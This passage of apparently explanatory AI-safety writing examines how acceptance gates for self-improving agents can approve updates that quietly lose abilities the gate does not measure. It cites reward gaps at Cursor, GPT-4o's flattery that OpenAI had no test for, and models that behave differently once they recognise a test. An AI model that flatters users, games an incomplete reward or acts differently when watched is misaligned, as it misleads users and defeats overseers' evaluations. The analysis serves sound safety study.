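Each update makes the agent fast at one more task but unable to do another that it used to solve slowly. The gate is correct by its own measure to accept each update, and no one is trying to cheat it. A Statistical Gödel Machine with the same time limit would also accept these updates, because the limit is part of its scoring rule.

The premise here is only that the gate does not measure everything that matters, and it fits real updates well. Cursor's reward did not count the edits that Composer avoided by asking questions, and OpenAI had no test for flattery. Testing also relies on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is weaker for models that recognise tests.

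Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger time limit, which would expose the loss in their example. It is an open question how fast the true score can fall when the updates adapt to that schedule. Longer runs would not have exposed GPT-4o's flattery, though. The theorems also don't cover gates that consult people, such as the expert testers whose doubts OpenAI set aside.
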